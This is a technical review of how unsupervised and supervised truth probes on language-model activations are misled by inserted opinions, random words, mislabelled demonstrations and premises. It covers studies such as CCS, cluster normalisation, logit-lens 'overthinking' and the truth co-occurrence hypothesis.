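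### How a linear probe could follow Alice

Alice's opinion appears in both halves of a pair, so a direction that encoded only her opinion would give both halves the same score, which violates consistency. To track her opinion, a linear probe needs a feature that reverses when the last word changes, such as whether that word matches it.

Let $r$, $a$ and $c$ be +1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative" in the review, Alice's opinion and the last word. Then $rc$ is +1 when the last word is correct, and $ac$ is +1 when it matches Alice. Suppose that the model has a direction for each,

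$$\phi(x) = c\,v + rc\,t + ac\,m + (\text{whatever both halves share})$$

If the reviews and opinions are balanced, normalisation removes only $c\,v$, and the two halves of a pair differ by

$$\tilde\phi(x^+) - \tilde\phi(x^-) = 2r\,t + 2a\,m$$

One of the simpler methods, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the direction of greatest variance. If $t$ and $m$ are perpendicular and Alice's opinions are random, PCA on these differences returns $t$ when $t$ is longer than $m$, and $m$ otherwise. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) gives an explanation of this kind, in which a feature shared by both halves combines with one that differs and misleads the probe.

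CCS also favours the direction along which the activations vary most, because the confidence term in its loss pulls the probe that way. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, retrained CCS probes on Llama-2-7B with one term of the loss removed. On film reviews, the full loss gave 87% accuracy, the confidence term alone gave 81%, and the consistency term alone gave 60%. The confidence term was meant only to block a trivial solution, but it contributes more to the accuracy than the consistency term, which expresses the logical requirement that motivated the method. Consistent with this, Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA gave the same answers more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would.

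### From random words to Alice

Farquhar and colleagues used Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B, and T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned version of T5-11B. They compared CCS with PCA and with k-means, which sorts the differences between the halves into two clusters. They ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues trained CCS ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss.

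In the first experiment, a random half of the film-review prompts ended with the word "Banana" and the rest ended with "Shed". The probes read the last token, which was the random word.

In the second experiment, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert on the sentiment of reviews and added, "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers." The review came next, then "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, and finally "What do you think? I think it is" and the label.

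The third prompt did not include Alice's opinion on the item in question. The task was to pick a text's topic from two choices, and worked examples showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company. The prompt explained that she was an anti-capitalist who avoided saying "company".

The table summarises the results for Chinchilla-70B. Because the inserted words and stated opinions were random, a probe that followed them perfectly would score about 50% on the reviews.

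| Addition to the prompt | Method | Accuracy on the true label | Agreement with the inserted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | CCS, PCA, k-means | high | – |
| "Banana" or "Shed" | PCA, k-means | 50% | high |
| "Banana" or "Shed" | CCS | 50% | seeds split, many at 100% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS, PCA, k-means | low | high, and CCS seeds no longer split |
| Alice's implied opinion, company texts | CCS | seeds split | almost half the seeds follow Alice |
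| Alice's implied opinion, company texts | PCA, k-means | high | low |

Logistic regression fitted with the true labels worked well in all the experiments.

The split among seeds is a problem for CCS because the runs differed only in the probe's random starting weights, yet some probes detected "Banana" perfectly and others did not. Schouten and Bloem remove this dependence by rewriting the search as an eigenproblem with an exact solution, and their accuracies are similar to those of CCS. But a feature for "matches Alice" reverses between the two halves as cleanly as one for "is correct", so solving the problem exactly gives no more reason to expect the probe to find correctness rather than agreement with Alice.

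The stated opinion had mostly the same effect in the other models and datasets, but the effect of the random words varied more. When the task was to identify a text's topic, PCA and k-means on Chinchilla still found the right answer despite "Banana" and "Shed". The random words also affected T5-FLAN-XXL less than the other two models.

### Is it Alice's opinion that the probes follow?

The prompt in the second experiment both asserts Alice's answer and makes it probable. If everyone copies Alice, whoever says "I think it is" will presumably copy her too. A probe that tracked text likelihood could therefore give the same result as one that tracked the asserted label. Farquhar and colleagues mention a simpler possibility, that the probe only detects whether the two labels, each "positive" or "negative", are the same word. That would produce the direction $m$ in the formula above even if the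 model represented nobody's opinion.

The third experiment avoids simple word matching but has a different problem. The probed text ends with 'Alice says "Choice 1"' or 'Alice says "Choice 2"', after a prompt explaining that Alice gives the wrong answer for companies. For a company text, the sentence reporting the wrong choice is arguably true, because that is what Alice would say. A probe whose output matches Alice's answer might be tracking the truth of the whole sentence, and counting this as an error assumes that only the text's topic matters.

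Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the third result in Mistral-7B, a model a tenth the size of Chinchilla. None of their CCS probes consistently gave Alice's answer, and PCA classified every company text correctly. The model's own answers did follow Alice, and its accuracy on these texts fell from 96% to 39%. So in this model the label-free probes tracked the topic even when its answers followed Alice. Laurito and colleagues think the smaller model may represent Alice's bias less prominently.

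Instruction tuning also weakened the effect. A single mention of Alice's opinion produced it in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but for T5-FLAN-XXL the prompt had to repeat the opinion several times, and even then the CCS results were more divided across seeds. This fits the idea that the methods find the most prominent feature. Results from models without instruction tuning may therefore overstate how easily a passing remark misleads a probe on a chat model.

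A newer experiment addresses some of these objections. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B, without instruction tuning, a maths problem with one correct and one incorrect solution. They added the sentence "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by the number from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Nobody in this prompt copies the professor. The probed text ends in "True" or "False", according to whether the first solution is better, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting whether the last word repeats the professor's answer. Most methods still lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

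Canavan and colleagues think the professor's answer does more damage because it is more salient to the model. They don't measure salience separately, so this remains a hypothesis, but they find similar behaviour without inserting anything into the prompt. On statements by politicians, the outputs of almost every method matched a statement's political leaning more closely than its accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy. This may be partly because an 8-billion-parameter model lacks the information to tell whether many of those claims are true.

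*Internal coherence maximisation*, a different kind of label-free method, has the same weakness. It looks for a set of logically consistent labels that the model can predict from one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that the method did no better than guessing when the "better" of two poems was defined as the one that mentioned the sun, a preference the model had no way to infer.

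### Repairing the normalisation

Ordinary normalisation subtracts one average for prompts that end in "positive" and another for those that end in "negative". Laurito and colleagues' cluster normalisation first sorts the pairs into groups, then subtracts these two averages within each group. If one group consisted of the pairs in which Alice says "positive", $a$ would be +1 throughout that group. The average for each ending would then include the matching direction $m$, so subtracting the averages would leave only the truth part, $rc\,t$.

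The sorting must not separate the pairs by the right answer, or the same subtraction would remove truth as well. Laurito and colleagues therefore cluster the average of each pair's two vectors, $\tfrac12[\phi(x^+)+\phi(x^-)]$. Anything that changes sign with the last word, including $rc\,t$, cancels in this average, while Alice's opinion stays. The review's own sentiment also stays if the model represents it before reaching the last word, which could be a weakness. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the average contains no information about the answer, and they say this seems to hold in practice.

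They tested the repair on Mistral-7B with 50 fits of each probe, scoring accuracy on the reviews:

| Method | With random words | With Alice's stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS, ordinary normalisation | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| CCS, cluster normalisation | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| PCA, ordinary normalisation | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| PCA, cluster normalisation | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 0.94 | 0.85 |

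Cluster normalisation recovers much of the loss from random words, but with Alice's opinion it helps CCS and barely changes PCA. Laurito and colleagues report that Alice's opinion influenced only a few of the CCS probes in this model, even though most scored near chance on the reviews. Many of the failed probes behind the 0.56 were therefore probably following neither Alice nor the review. Across six models, cluster normalisation usually helped, though less with opinions than with random words. In Phi-2, however, it made the probes worse at detecting sentiment when Alice's opinion was present.

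Canavan and colleagues tried the repair on their maths problems with the professor's answer and found no appreciable improvement for either CCS or PCA. The repair also doesn't address prompts that name a person but give no opinion from them. When Laurito and colleagues introduced a set of factual claims with instructions to a careful "Professor Smith", PCA's accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.79 under both kinds of normalisation. Accuracy was also 0.79 when they kept the instructions but removed the professor, so the name probably made little difference. Logistic regression scored 0.81 with all three prompts.

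These results undermine the original reason for trusting a label-free probe. A low loss doesn't show that the probe has found a truth direction, and a fix for one known distraction may not work for another. Researchers still have to check the probe against reliable labels, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Supervised probes under the same test

The supervised results show that the model's activations still contained information about the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues tested logistic regression on the same examples they had fitted it to, which can make a probe look more accurate than it is. Laurito and colleagues held back 30% of their data for testing, so their score of 0.85 is better evidence that a linear probe can recover a review's sentiment despite Alice's opinion.

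But in both cases the researchers fitted the probe on prompts that already contained the random opinions. About half of those prompts were conflict cases, so a probe that tracked Alice's opinion would have fitted the labels badly. In the formula, Alice's opinion averages out when we compare prompts with correct and incorrect endings, and the difference of means is $2t$. These results show what a probe can learn from such data, but they are weak evidence of how a probe fitted on plain statements and then frozen would behave on a prompt containing an opinion.

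If such a frozen probe has weights $w$, the part of its score that depends on the ending, leaving out the effect of the word itself, is

$$rc\,(w^\top t) + ac\,(w^\top m)$$

If both products are positive, the two terms have opposite signs when Alice is wrong, and the probe's output agrees with Alice's opinion if $w^\top m$ is the larger product. Plain statements contain no opinion to match, so fitting the probe on them does not directly limit $w^\top m$.

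Canavan and colleagues come closest to testing this. Among other methods, they fitted a probe with labels on Marks and Tegmark's "larger than" sentences and applied it unchanged to the maths problems. They report that every method lost accuracy when the professor's answer was present, and this probe was also among those that followed political leaning rather than accuracy. Number comparisons are a narrow basis for a truth probe, and Marks and Tegmark's own probes fitted on them had often failed on "smaller than" sentences. A probe fitted on more varied statements might lose less accuracy when the professor's answer is present.

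## False demonstrations and false sentences earlier in the prompt

Alice and the professor gave opinions on the item the probe had to classify. Earlier text can also mislead a model by setting a pattern of false answers, without mentioning that item. The paper that introduced CCS includes a small test of this.

### A prefix of absurd answers

Burns and colleagues began every prompt with the same short list of questions and answers. According to the list, people in the United States live for 10 years, Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955, the square root of banana is 42, and the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. A model trained to imitate text should continue the pattern and answer the next question wrongly, even if its activations contain the right answer.

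The prefix lowered the accuracy of the answers given by UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. In the other five models, the accuracy of the model's own answers changed by at most 3.2 percentage points, and in two of them it rose. The evidence that CCS stays accurate when a prompt misleads the model therefore comes from UnifiedQA alone.

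Even in that model, the result depends on which part the probe reads. The figures above come from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the input. When Burns and colleagues instead fitted CCS on the decoder, which writes the answer, the misleading prompt lowered its accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as in the accuracy of the model's answers.

It is also unclear whether the prefix did damage because its answers were false. A prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the model may have handled an unusual opening badly. On film reviews, the prefix shifted probability from "positive" and "negative" to irrelevant tokens, many of them numbers like those in the list. Also, CCS accuracy is calculated using whichever reading of the probe is more accurate, so a probe that switched to the opposite answer on every question would have kept its score.

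### Demonstrations with the wrong labels

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) built a stronger test from demonstrations, or worked examples in the prompt. The model sees up to 40 labeled texts and then labels a new one. They used 14 classification datasets, for tasks such as sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase and topic, and a toy dataset in which the model sorts words like "beet" into plants, sports and animals. They tested 11 models, all now old, with 410 million to 20 billion parameters.

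They made the demonstrations misleading in three ways. Permuted labels swap the classes consistently, so that every positive review gets the label "negative" and vice versa. Random labels follow no pattern. In the half-correct prompts, half the labels are right and the rest are permuted. To correct for a model's general preference for one word, they used calibrated accuracy, which on a two-class task counts an answer as right if the correct label gets more probability than that label's median probability over the dataset.

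With 40 demonstrations, the accuracy of GPT-J (6 billion parameters) was 0.28 lower with permuted labels than with correct ones. It was 0.15 lower with random labels and 0.12 lower when half the labels were correct. The last two figures should be close, since a random label on a two-class task is right half the time.

The permuted labels might have confused the model, or the model might have copied them. The two explanations predict different errors on tasks with more than two classes, and Halawi and colleagues found that GPT-J copied the labels. By the fortieth demonstration, GPT-J chose the specific wrong label that the demonstrations implied at double the initial rate.

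Copying isn't necessarily a mistake, though. Permuted labels follow a rule, and a model that calls a glowing review "negative" after 40 such examples may have inferred the task correctly, just as it would if the prompt had said to reverse the labels. The demonstrations and the task then call for the same answer, so accuracy alone can't show whether the model is copying the demonstrations or following the rule.

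### Decoding the answer at each layer

To see where in the model the wrong answer arises, Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens, a technique that the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A language model ends by converting the last layer's vector $h_L$ into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary:

$$\text{logits} = W_U \cdot \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_L)$$

LayerNorm rescales the vector, and the matrix $W_U$ has one row for each token. The logit lens applies the same step to an earlier layer:

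$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U \cdot \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)$$

Applying the logit lens at layer $\ell$ requires no fitting, unlike a probe, and is equivalent to deleting every layer after $\ell$. If "positive" outscores "negative" at layer 10, the model would have output "positive" had it stopped there.

With correct demonstrations, decoded accuracy tends to rise from layer to layer. With permuted labels, it follows a similar path at first, then falls. Halawi and colleagues call the point where the two diverge the critical layer, and locate it where the accuracy gap first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the critical layer was between layers 13 and 14 for all but two datasets. It was at layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama-2-7B. They call the decline after this point "overthinking" because stopping the model early would have given better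 answers.

The next table shows GPT-J's accuracy, averaged over the 14 datasets, when they removed different components after layer 16.

| Removed after layer 16 | Permuted labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| All layers | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Attention only | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| MLPs only | 38.0% | 65.8% |

Removing late attention helps as much as removing the entire late layers, while removing the MLPs has almost no effect. This makes sense if the late layers are copying labels from the demonstrations, because only attention can move information between positions.

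Removing GPT-J's late layers recovers only about 10 of the 28 points of accuracy lost with permuted labels. At layer 16, accuracy is already 16 points lower with permuted labels than with correct ones, so the false labels have had much of their effect by then. The same treatment gained less in two other models, 2.7 points in GPT2-XL and 0.9 points in GPT-NeoX, the latter within the standard error.

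More importantly for truth probes, the logit lens shows which label word the model is closest to outputting at the last token of the prompt, not whether the model represents that word as true. The word could be right at layer 12 and wrong at layer 28 without the model representing its final answer as false. The early answer might come only from an association between praise and the word "positive", before the model has applied the rule in the demonstrations.

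One check in the paper fits this explanation. When Halawi and colleagues replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in a set of film reviews, decoding from earlier layers no longer beat chance. The correct answers from the middle layers therefore depended on the ordinary meaning of the labels.

Halawi and colleagues point out that a probe could recover the right answer at any layer where the lens does, but the lens can miss answers that a probe would find. Poor lens accuracy in the last layers shows that the model no longer favours the right answer, but a truth probe might still recover it there.

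### Heads that copy the false labels

An attention module consists of several heads, each of which selects earlier positions to read from and adds what it finds to the current position. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came next. Halawi and colleagues looked for a variant that matches classes instead of tokens. Given "beet" as the word to classify, such a head would attend to the labels after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale", and if those labels said "sport", it would promote "sport". They call these false induction heads, and score each head $h$ by

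$$\mathrm{PM}^h = \sum_{i\,:\,\text{same class}} \mathrm{Att}^h(x, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i\,:\,\text{other class}} \mathrm{Att}^h(x, y_i)$$

where $\mathrm{Att}^h(x, y_i)$ is the attention from the new item $x$ to the label $y_i$ of demonstration $i$, and $n$ is the number of possible labels. A head that attends equally to every label scores about zero when the classes are balanced.

They used only the toy dataset to pick the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total. They then set those heads' outputs to zero and tested the model on the other 14 datasets. The gap between correct and permuted demonstrations shrank by 38.9% on average, with little loss when the demonstrations were correct. Removing five random heads barely reduced the gap. The chosen heads also raised the logit of the wrong label by 6.5 more than that of the right one. For random sets of five heads,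 this difference averaged −0.04.

This is good evidence that these heads contribute to copying, but they account for well under half of it. With half-correct labels, removing them reduced the gap by only 15% on average, and on some datasets the gap grew. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) identifies two more groups of heads that help process false demonstrations. It also warns against removing such heads to make a model more truthful, because they contribute to useful abilities such as solving ciphers.

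In models from the past two years, copying involves many more heads. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traced it in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each demonstration into the vector at its label token. About ninety heads in the upper layers compare the class of the new item with those stored classes and copy the labels of the demonstrations that match. Together these heads can determine the answer, though no single head has much effect.

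Gao and Gao also measured how strongly the demonstrations compete with the meanings of the labels. They gave each prompt once with natural labels, such as "animal" for sentences about animals, and once with the labels exchanged. Let $m$ be the log probability of the label that the demonstrations call for minus that of the other label. If $R$ is the part of $m$ that follows the demonstrations and $P$ is the part that follows word meaning, then

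$$m_{\text{natural}} = R + P, \qquad m_{\text{exchanged}} = R - P$$

so half the sum of the two measurements gives $R$ and half the difference gives $P$. Across the three models, $R$ was about 2.7 to 2.9 and $P$ about 2.2 to 2.7, in natural-log units. The two nearly cancel when the labels are exchanged, which leaves the model close to undecided.

On this account, when a model answers wrongly after false demonstrations, the demonstrations have only somewhat more influence on the answer than word meaning does. This is hard to reconcile with a simple picture in which early layers contain the truth and late layers overwrite it, because Gao and Gao conclude that word meaning also influences the answer through the late layers.

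*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested a more extreme prompt, in which all eight demonstrations had the same label and the new item belonged to the other class. Accuracy fell to 12% or less in six models with up to 8 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the logit lens gave the right answer almost every time at layers 9 to 11 but never at layer 14.

The comparison condition weakens this apparent case of dramatic overthinking, because lens accuracy also fell from nearly 100% to 49% with balanced, correct labels. Liu scores only items from one class, such as those whose right answer is "dog", so middle layers that favoured "dog" for every item would also score 100%. The output collapses in the same way when the classes are swapped, but the lens results still need the same check.

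Liu also found an effect that false induction heads can't explain. When the demonstrations used five different nonsense words as labels, so that there was no single wrong label to copy, four models gave those words a combined 42% to 67% of the probability and gave the right answer less than 0.2%. In Pythia-1B, zeroing the heads that most promoted the wrong label did not restore the right answer, but replacing the attention outputs of three layers with those from a correctly labelled prompt recovered 98% of the lost probability.

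Most of these results are for base models, which have had no instruction tuning. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, putting the prompt in the usual chat format reduced the accuracy gap to 18 points, while tuned models given raw text had gaps of 52 to 87 points.

### Choosing a layer for the probe

Fitting a truth probe to late layers at the last token of a prompt is risky, because the vector there increasingly encodes the answer the model is about to give, and false demonstrations can change that answer. This also fits the UnifiedQA results, where CCS lost accuracy in the decoder but not in the encoder.

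Probes that read very early layers can fail in a different way, by scoring false negated sentences above true ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France". The probes were nearly perfect on such sentences from layer 4, but between layers 4 and 10 their AUROCs on negated sentences were near 0. They worked on both kinds of sentence only from the middle layers on.

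Poulis and colleagues explain this using the general and polarity-sensitive directions from *Truth is Universal*. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounts for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general direction for about 0.1. The shares are equal at layer 12, and the general direction dominates in later layers. *Truth is Universal* analysed layer 12, so its two-dimensional picture may describe a transition between layers rather than the whole model.

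Middle layers also seem best for probing when the prompt contains relevant background text. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured the angle between two vectors that separate true from false answers, one computed with such text in the prompt and one without. In four models, the two vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and most closely aligned in the middle ones. In three of the four, they moved apart again in later layers when the text contradicted what the model had learned in training. A frozen probe from a middle layer should therefore transfer better to a prompt with added text, although the vectors never fully aligned.

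But the best layer varies. Poulis and colleagues found that the truth of arithmetic statements became decodable at much later layers than that of simple facts. A critical layer measured at the last token of a list of demonstrations also may not apply at the full stop of a statement, where the model isn't about to produce a label.

Choosing the layer by the probe's performance on conflict cases is safer than choosing it by ordinary held-out accuracy. Comparing the probe with the logit lens at the same layer also helps, as Bashkansky and colleagues (2023) did for CCS in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*. If the lens does equally well, the probe may provide no information beyond the model's intermediate prediction.

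### Why a model might track the truth of earlier text

The experiments with demonstrations concern a model's answers. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests why a truth direction might also be sensitive to earlier text. Its "truth co-occurrence hypothesis" is that true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones. If this holds, a model can predict text better by tracking whether the text so far has been true. After a sentence calling the moon landing a hoax, for instance, "the Earth is flat" becomes more likely.

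As evidence, they use 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled about 71,000 descriptions of events as certainly true or certainly false. Only 2.1% of the descriptions were certainly false, but two descriptions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance.

This is weak support, because "certainly false" in this kind of annotation normally means that the article presents the event as not having happened, as in "the two sides did not sign the agreement". That sentence may be true. The clustering could therefore show that some articles report more non-events than others, not that false claims tend to appear together.

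For their theoretical argument, which doesn't depend on the news data, Ravfogel and colleagues built an artificial language in which every text has four tokens, $x\,y\,x'\,y'$. The tokens $x$ and $x'$ are subjects, such as "the capital of France", and $y$ and $y'$ are attributes, such as "Paris". Each subject has one correct attribute, $g(x)$. With probability $\rho$, both attributes in a text are correct. Otherwise both are random choices from a set $A$ of attributes.

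Suppose that a model has memorised every correct attribute and must predict $y'$. If it ignores the first pair, the best it can do is to give the correct attribute a probability of

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{|A|}$$

and share the rest equally among the others. If it first checks whether $y$ was correct, it can be certain of $y'$ in true texts and spread its guesses evenly in false ones. When there are many attributes, checking reduces the average prediction loss by

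$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. The saving is a full bit when half the texts are true, and about 0.08 bits when 99% of them are. It is zero if every text is true, since the first pair then says nothing new about the second.

### How a simplified transformer encodes truth

Ravfogel and colleagues first trained a one-layer transformer with a single attention head, no MLP, and attention fixed to average all positions so far. Let $e_z$ be the input vector for token $z$, and let $u_z$ be the output vector that makes the model predict it. The matrix $W$, which determines what attention adds to the stream, comes to act approximately as follows, leaving out the terms for position:

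$$We_x = -\alpha_1 e_x + \beta_1 u_{g(x)}, \qquad We_y = \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta_2 u_y$$

All four coefficients are positive, and $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject to which attribute $y$ belongs.

If the text pairs "the capital of France" with "Paris", the subject adds a vector for predicting "Paris" and subtracts its own input vector. The attribute "Paris" adds the input vector for "the capital of France" and subtracts the vector for predicting "Paris". These contributions cancel at least partly, and completely if the coefficients are equal. If the text has "Rome" instead, the contributions involve different subjects and attributes, so they don't cancel. A false pair therefore leaves a longer vector in the residual stream than a true pair.

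The next step, normalisation, divides the vector by its length. Suppose all four coefficients are 1 and the model is at the first attribute. The stream contains $e_y$ and a position vector, each of length 1, plus half the sum of the two contributions. Its squared length is 2 for a true pair and $2 + 4\times\tfrac14 = 3$ for a false one. After normalisation, the component along the position vector is $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$ for true pairs and $1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.58$ for false ones, so a linear probe can separate them. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe could separate the pairs at this position before normalisation.

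The same effect adjusts the model's confidence. At the second subject, the vector is shorter after a true first pair than after a false one, so normalisation makes the logits larger and the prediction of $g(x')$ sharper.

In this artificial language, the true attribute is the one that most often follows a subject, so truth and text likelihood give the same labels. The model compares the text with a stored association. This setup gives a reason why a linear "truth" signal could arise, but no reason to expect the signal to track truth rather than a common misconception.

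### Memorisation first, truth encoding later

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained all the parameters of a one-layer model, including its attention, on data in which 99% of texts were true. The model memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches, and at that stage it predicted them confidently even after a false pair. A linear probe could tell true texts from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts. At around the same time, the model became less confident after false pairs.

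A higher share of true texts delayed the second stage, as one would expect when the benefit is smaller. The encoding still appeared when 99.9% of texts were true, but never at 100%. Without false texts, the model learned to attend only to the current subject, so information about the first pair never reached the position where the model predicts $y'$. In the simplified model, which could not change its attention, a truth direction appeared even without false texts. False statements that occur together are therefore not always necessary for a truth direction to form, though they make it useful for a model that controls its own attention to keep one.

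The two stages also appeared when they trained small transformers with MLPs on pairs of English sentences from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts and altered versions of them. In a full-sized model, the stages overlap. The next table shows results for saved checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, tested on the last of four statements when the first three were all true or all false. The probe classifies whether the surrounding context is true, and the last column shows how much more spread out the model's prediction is after false statements than after true ones.

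| Training step | Correct completions | AUROC for truth of the context | Extra entropy after false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 | 0.286 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.76 | 0.329 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 | 0.419 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.518 |

Between steps 80,000 and 143,000, the entropy difference grew by about a quarter, while the other two measures rose only slightly. But most of the truth signal had developed while the model was still learning facts. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this is because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training. In Pythia, the signal builds up over many layers, and they found no sign that normalisation creates it, so the simplified transformer's mechanism probably isn't the main one in large models.

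### False sentences in front of Llama-3-8B

If the hypothesis is right, false sentences should make a real model less likely to complete the next sentence correctly. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this by giving Llama-3-8B sentences about which language a person speaks, each preceded by sentences of the same kind that were either all true or all false. With two preceding sentences, the correct language was about 4.6 times less likely when they were false than when they were true, a drop of 1.52 in log probability.

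The drop could have other explanations. The false sentences pair people with the wrong languages, so the model might infer that the pairing is arbitrary without representing any sentence as false. The comparison also lacks a condition with no preceding sentences, so part of the difference could come from true sentences helping the model rather than only from false sentences hurting it.

They then intervened on the truth direction, which they computed as the difference between the mean activations for true and false sentences. At layer 11, where their classifier worked best, they added three times that difference to the activations at every position. The probability of the correct language tended to rise, even after false sentences. This suggests that the direction influences how much the model relies on what it has memorised, as the hypothesis predicts. But the added vector was large, and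 they report no comparison with a random vector of the same size. They also computed the direction from sentences about languages, so it might encode whether a person and a language go together.

If a truth direction does carry information about earlier text, a frozen probe could mix it with the truth of the statement being judged. Let $t$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, let $c$ be the same for the text before it, and suppose the probe's score is

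$$s = a\,t + d\,c$$

with $a$ and $d$ both positive. If every statement in a test follows the same false passage, $d\,c$ lowers all the scores equally and the AUROC doesn't change. If some statements follow true passages and others follow false ones, a false statement after a true passage scores $d - a$, and a true statement after a false passage scores $a - d$. The probe ranks this pair wrongly whenever $d$ is larger than $a$.

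A probe can therefore pass a test where every prompt opens the same way and still fail when the openings vary. The Pythia results show that a linear probe can detect whether earlier text was true. They do not show that this information lies along the direction that separates true statements from false ones. To measure $d$, researchers would have to keep the statement fixed, change the text before it, and see how far a frozen probe's score moves.

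## Premises and passages stated before the claim

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested how far earlier text moves a truth probe's score by keeping a claim fixed and changing the sentence before it. Unlike in tests with absurd or mislabelled examples, the earlier sentence is often relevant to the claim. If a prompt has said that a picture shows four children playing in water, the children are more likely to be wet, and the probe's score for that claim should change. Some sensitivity to earlier text is therefore correct, but it is difficult to say how much the score should move and in which direction.

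### Taking a premise as true, or weighing it

Schouten and colleagues call the earlier sentence the premise, $Q$, and the claim the hypothesis, $H$. In one example, $Q$ is "December is during the winter for New York" and $H$ is "In New York, days are shortest in December". They distinguish three beliefs a probe might read.

A prior belief, $P(H)$, ignores the premise. A conditional belief takes the premise as true because the prompt asserts it, so it is $P(H \mid Q)$ when the prompt affirms the premise and $P(H \mid \text{not } Q)$ when the prompt denies it. A marginal belief relies on the model's own view of the premise:

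$$P(H \mid Q)\,P(Q) + P(H \mid \text{not } Q)\,P(\text{not } Q)$$

A conditional belief depends on whether the prompt affirms or denies the premise. A marginal belief depends on what the model already treats as true, so affirming or denying the premise in the prompt makes no difference to it.

By the rules of probability, the marginal belief should equal the prior, $P(H)$. The two could still differ in a real model if it doesn't apply everything it knows to every question. For example, a mention of winter, even in a denial, might lead it to use a fact about the seasons that it would otherwise have left out.

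Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns the hypothesis about December a probability of 0.60 when it appears alone. Once the prompt mentions winter, the model assigns the hypothesis 0.90 if December is in winter there and 0.40 if not, and it assigns a probability of 0.9 to December being in winter there. Its marginal belief in the hypothesis is then $0.9 \times 0.90 + 0.1 \times 0.40 = 0.85$. The table shows what three imaginary probes would output.

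| Text before the hypothesis (invented scores) | Probe that takes the premise as asserted | Probe that weighs the premise by the model's own belief | Probe that also reacts to irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The premise, called correct | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| The premise, called incorrect | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| An unrelated statement | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| The premise with scrambled letters | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

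### Four error scores

Let $p(h)$ be the probe's score for the hypothesis alone, and let $p(h; q^+)$ and $p(h; q^-)$ be its scores after an affirmed and a denied premise. Schouten and colleagues define the premise effect as

$$PE = p(h; q^+) - p(h)$$

and call its average absolute size the probe's premise sensitivity. They measure errors in multiples of the premise effect, so that they can compare probes that react strongly to premises with probes that react weakly. With $\tilde q$ for the scrambled premise and $q'$ for the unrelated one, the scores are

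$$E_1 = \frac{|p(h;\tilde q) - p(h)|}{|PE|}, \qquad E_2 = \frac{|p(h;q') - p(h)|}{|PE|}$$

$$E_3 = \max\Big\{\frac{p(h;q^-) - p(h)}{PE},\, 0\Big\}, \qquad E_4 = \frac{|p(h;q^-) - p(h;q^+)|}{|PE|}$$

$E_1$ and $E_2$ should be zero for any kind of belief, since gibberish and unrelated facts have no bearing on the hypothesis. $E_3$ penalises a probe that doesn't behave like a conditional belief. If affirming the premise raises the score, denying it should lower the score or leave it unchanged, and $E_3$ counts any movement in the same direction. $E_4$ penalises a probe that doesn't behave like a marginal belief, for which the two scores should be equal.

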